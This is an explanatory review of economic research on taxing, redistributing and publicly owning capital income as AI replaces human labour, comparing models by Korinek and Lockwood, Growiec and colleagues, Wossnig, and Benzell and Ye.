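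The argument against capital taxes applies only to the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Anything above that is a rent, and the government can tax it without discouraging the investment. Land and radio spectrum earn rents, and so may AI companies with few competitors. Taxes on rents raise little today, partly because officials struggle to tell rents from rewards for risk. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to start developing ways to separate the two, since the revenue will matter more as capital's share of income grows.

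They apply the same distinctions to proposed AI taxes. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes, works as a consumption tax if only households pay it, but makes production less efficient if businesses also pay. Taxes on computing hardware and robots fall on capital, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep them mostly for the second stage.

In that stage, AI systems produce most output and use a growing part of it themselves, for example to build more AI. A consumption tax misses income that nobody spends, so the government has to tax AI's capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this problem to harvesting a growing forest. With log utility, the best annual harvest equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital. If the utility curvature θ is 2 and capital can grow by 20 percent a year, the best harvest is about 11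 percent, because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to postpone consumption.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much if AI systems had escaped human control. If people remain in charge, he thinks the proposed tax changes are less radical than they sound, because most rich countries already tax consumption heavily and most also tax capital income. He defends capital taxes partly because they help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax models leave out. He would also rather subsidise work than pay everyone an income. Korinek and Lockwood would tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job.

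### Where income goes when AI can replace people

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka rank the options differently in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, because they ask which policies reduce inequality and do not weigh this against lost investment. In their framework, production needs physical capital, K, and cognitive work to direct it, S. People (H) and AI software (AI) supply the cognitive work:

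Y = (α·K^θ + (1 − α)·S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here θ is an exponent in the production function, separate from the curvature of utility. It is negative, which means that machines and cognitive work need each other. K includes robots and compute, the hardware that AI runs on. The value of ω depends on the stage AI has reached:

- While AI is a tool, ω is negative, and AI and people need each other too.
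- When AI can do some essential tasks alone, ω is positive for those tasks and negative for the rest.
- When AI can do every essential task alone, ω is positive throughout, and production no longer needs people.

The table shows the first and last stages. K and H stay at 1 while the amount of AI increases, with α and β at 0.5, θ at −1, and ω at −1 or 0.5.

| Amount of AI | Share of income, AI as a tool | Share of income, AI can do everything |
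|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital 50%, people 25%, software 25% | Capital 50%, people 25%, software 25% |
| 10 | Capital 65%, people 32%, software 3% | Capital 81%, people 5%, software 14% |
| 100 | Capital 66%, people 33%, software under 1% | Capital 97%, people under 1%, software 3% |

Most of the income goes to whichever input is scarce. If AI is a tool, more of it makes people scarcer by comparison, and their share of income rises. In the middle stage, when AI can do some tasks but not others, people move into the tasks that only they can do. Their share eventually rises too, although software may earn a large share for longer. Once AI can do everything, people are no longer scarce. Software is cheap to copy, so hardware is the only scarce input left, and its owners receive nearly all the income.

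This last result depends on software outpacing hardware. If investors built compute and robots as fast as cognitive work expanded, capital's share would settle below 100 percent. Growiec and colleagues assume that software and hardware grow at the same rate in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a capital share that approaches 100 percent. AI companies with few rivals could also keep charging high prices for software that costs little to copy.

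### Which policies keep working

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by how much they reduce inequality at each stage. Each policy in the table pays for a universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, except universal basic capital, which gives every person an ownership stake in productive capital.

| Policy | While production still needs people | Once AI can do everything | Main weakness |
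|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Works | Works | People may sell their stakes if the law allows it |
| Tax on capital, compute or robots | Works | Works | Owners can move or hide capital |
| Permits to build compute or robots | Work | Work | Inspectors have to monitor construction |
| Tax on land or energy | Works less strongly | Works less strongly | Natural resources earn under 5% of income |
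| Consumption tax | Works less strongly | Works less strongly | Misses income that owners or AI systems reinvest |
| Token tax | Helps only temporarily | Helps only temporarily | Software's share of income shrinks |

A basic income has to grow with the economy. If a government fixed it at 10 percent of today's average income and incomes grew by 10 percent a year, it would be worth 1.5 percent of average income after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues propose linking the payment to capital income. Universal basic capital grows automatically, because people own part of the capital.

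A capital tax that funds a basic income can in principle give people the same incomes as universal basic capital. But a small group still owns the capital and has reason to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits. Permits to build robots or data centres have the same drawback, although they are harder to evade than the tax because companies have to buy them before construction starts.

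*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests a wealth tax, which Growiec and colleagues mention only briefly. Wossnig measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. A 1 percent annual tax lowers the coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to 0.19, and raising the rate above 2 percent brings no further benefit. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the government in his model takes over shares at book value without affecting their price. He also finds that a basic income funded by an income tax of only 15 percent leads to runaway public debt.

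### A simulated capital grant

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) gives an early estimate of how a capital grant would affect different generations. It models 17 regions and follows people from birth to age 100 in three earnings groups: the top 4 percent, the next 20 percent, and the remaining 76 percent, whom it calls low-skilled. In its main scenario, automation speeds up tenfold and capital's share of American income rises from 34 to 60 percent by 2060.

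The simulated grant gives Americans aged 21 to 35, except the highest earners, $500 a year until 2030. The government also penalises young people for spending early, so that each saves about $50,000 more. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 are better off, but the middle group is worse off. GDP is 0.5 percent lower by 2050 and 5 percent lower by 2100, and welfare falls in the long run.

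Benzell and Ye give several reasons. The subsidy requires higher taxes, and low-skilled people work less in middle age because they have more income from capital. Most of the extra saving flows into world markets and adds little to American investment. The policy also makes young people save more than they want to, which is a loss in the model. Someone who thinks young people save too little would judge the policy more favourably.

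The grant is a weak test of universal basic capital because it subsidises saving for a few years, whereas most proposals would give people a lasting stake in AI companies. Benzell and Ye expect that keeping the saving requirement without the subsidy would be better for GDP. The larger loss in 2100 is also hard to attribute to payments that stop in 2030. Wossnig's later simulation measures inequality and public debt but not welfare, so it doesn't settle the question.

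In the same model, a basic income of $5,000 a year funded by a progressive income tax or a value-added tax does more for low-skilled Americans of every generation, and lowers GDP by only 2 to 3 percent by 2050. If the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund the payments, companies would leave and every group would be worse off.

### Building a public fund

A government can also own capital on everyone's behalf through a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that usually holds shares and bonds. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital earns almost 55 percent of GDP. A fund that owned about a sixth of all capital would receive 9 percent of GDP, enough to compensate cognitive workers as a group. In practice, the stake would have to be larger because some capital income goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

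Building such a stake takes a long time. Suppose a government sets aside 1 percent of GDP a year, the fund earns 5 percent a year and the economy grows by 2 percent. After 20 years the fund is worth about 27 percent of GDP and can pay out roughly 1 percent of GDP a year. Faster AI progress would raise the payout, but the share prices the government pays already reflect what investors expect from AI. The fund therefore works best as insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood describe it, because it pays most if AI turns out to be more powerful than expected, which is also when wage taxes bring in too little.

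*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a quicker route, where companies hand over ownership units in return for large public research grants, computing capacity or government contracts. Because the exchange is voluntary, it should discourage investment less than a compulsory transfer of shares would.

Since 1982, Alaska has used the income from a public fund to pay nearly every resident the same yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties goes into the fund. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

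Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and invests the state's petroleum income abroad through a fund. By 2025 the fund owned about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and was worth more than 3 million kroner per resident. The government spends about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which pays for roughly a quarter of its budget, and gives residents no dividend. Norway can charge such a high tax because companies cannot move the oil fields abroad. An AI company can move its models and profits much more easily, so few countries could build an AI fund in the same way.

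### Countries that own little AI

Wossnig models a country, such as Britain, that buys AI from foreign companies. He assumes these companies charge a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value of AI-assisted cognitive work. The fee comes to about 13 percent of the country's output each year, and the companies use it to buy local capital. The table shows how much different taxes raise and how much of the country's capital foreigners end up owning.

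| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Corporate tax misses the licence fees because local firms deduct them as a cost. A wealth tax on residents misses them too, since the owners live abroad. Requiring companies to keep their servers in the country makes no lasting difference. The best taxes apply where customers pay or when the money crosses the border, but tax treaties usually cap rates on licence fees well below 30 percent. The ownership figures are near the upper limit because foreign companies in this version of the model can spend their income only on local assets.

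In Wossnig's model, competition drives down the return on hardware, while the owners of leading AI models keep a lasting rent. Growiec and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about who profits from AI. A levy on AI revenue will remain useful if Wossnig is right. But if hardware becomes the bottleneck, such a levy will raise less and less, and governments will need to tax or own the hardware. With a fund that holds shares in both chip makers and AI companies, governments would not need to know which of them is right.

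Such a fund could also help a country that imports AI. If British customers provided 3 percent of an AI company's profits, a British fund that owned 3 percent of its shares would earn the same amount back. But the fund would have to buy the shares, and poor countries have the least money to do so. Korinek considers the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect poor countries' catch-up growth to slow or stop once machines can replace cheap labour. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, countries that adopt AI late also lose investment to those that adopt it early.

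### Whether to act before the labour share falls

The political argument for acting early is that workers have more power now than they may have later. Employers need their labour, so strikes are costly, and governments need their taxes. Both kinds of influence weaken as the labour share falls, while the owners of AI become better able to block redistribution. An existing dividend is easier to defend, although Alaska's cut to its dividend shows that legal protection is still needed.

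Ownership may also be much harder to spread later. Trammell reports that the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares in the United States is already above 0.9, and that much AI wealth is growing in private companies that small investors can't buy into. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Households all try to save more than one another, which leaves their relative wealth unchanged but raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. If a government waited to buy shares for the public until investors expected transformative AI soon, it would have to borrow at those rates.

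Waiting has advantages too, since the forecasts may be wrong. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel's claim that only a global, progressive tax on capital can prevent extreme inequality. He accepts that capital's share of income may rise, but thinks it could stop at 60 or 70 percent, partly because rapid progress quickly makes AI equipment obsolete. As long as people still work, a capital tax can hurt them by reducing the machinery that makes their labour valuable.

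A tax on the return to capital can reduce workers' income by more than it raises. Suppose investors require a 4 percent return after tax, equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year, and labour's share of income stays at 60 percent. A 30 percent tax on the net return would eventually lower wages by 11 percent. Workers would lose 6.6 percent of the original GDP and the tax would raise only 5.7 percent, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. If labour's share were 20 percent, wages would fall by half, and workers would lose 10 percent of the original GDP while the tax raised 6.4 percent. The problem goes away only when people earn almost nothing from work, which supports Korinek and Lockwood's decision to leave such taxes until last.

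This objection does not apply to every early reform. Consumption taxes and taxes on rents do not reduce the return on new investment, and neither does a fund that buys shares at the market price. These are also the measures a government would regret least if AI did not become transformative. Suppose an early reform brings a benefit of 10 if AI becomes transformative and a loss of 1 if it does not. A government that would have a 70 percent chance of passing the reform later should act now if it thinks transformative AI is more than 25 percent likely. If that chance were 90 percent, the threshold would be 50 percent.

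A government could pass a capital tax now that would take effect only if the labour share fell below a certain level. The prospect of a future tax can discourage investment before the tax starts, but AI hardware wears out quickly. At the 18 percent annual depreciation that Wossnig assumes, computing equipment bought today would keep only 14 percent of its value after ten years, so a tax that began then would hardly affect the decision to buy it.
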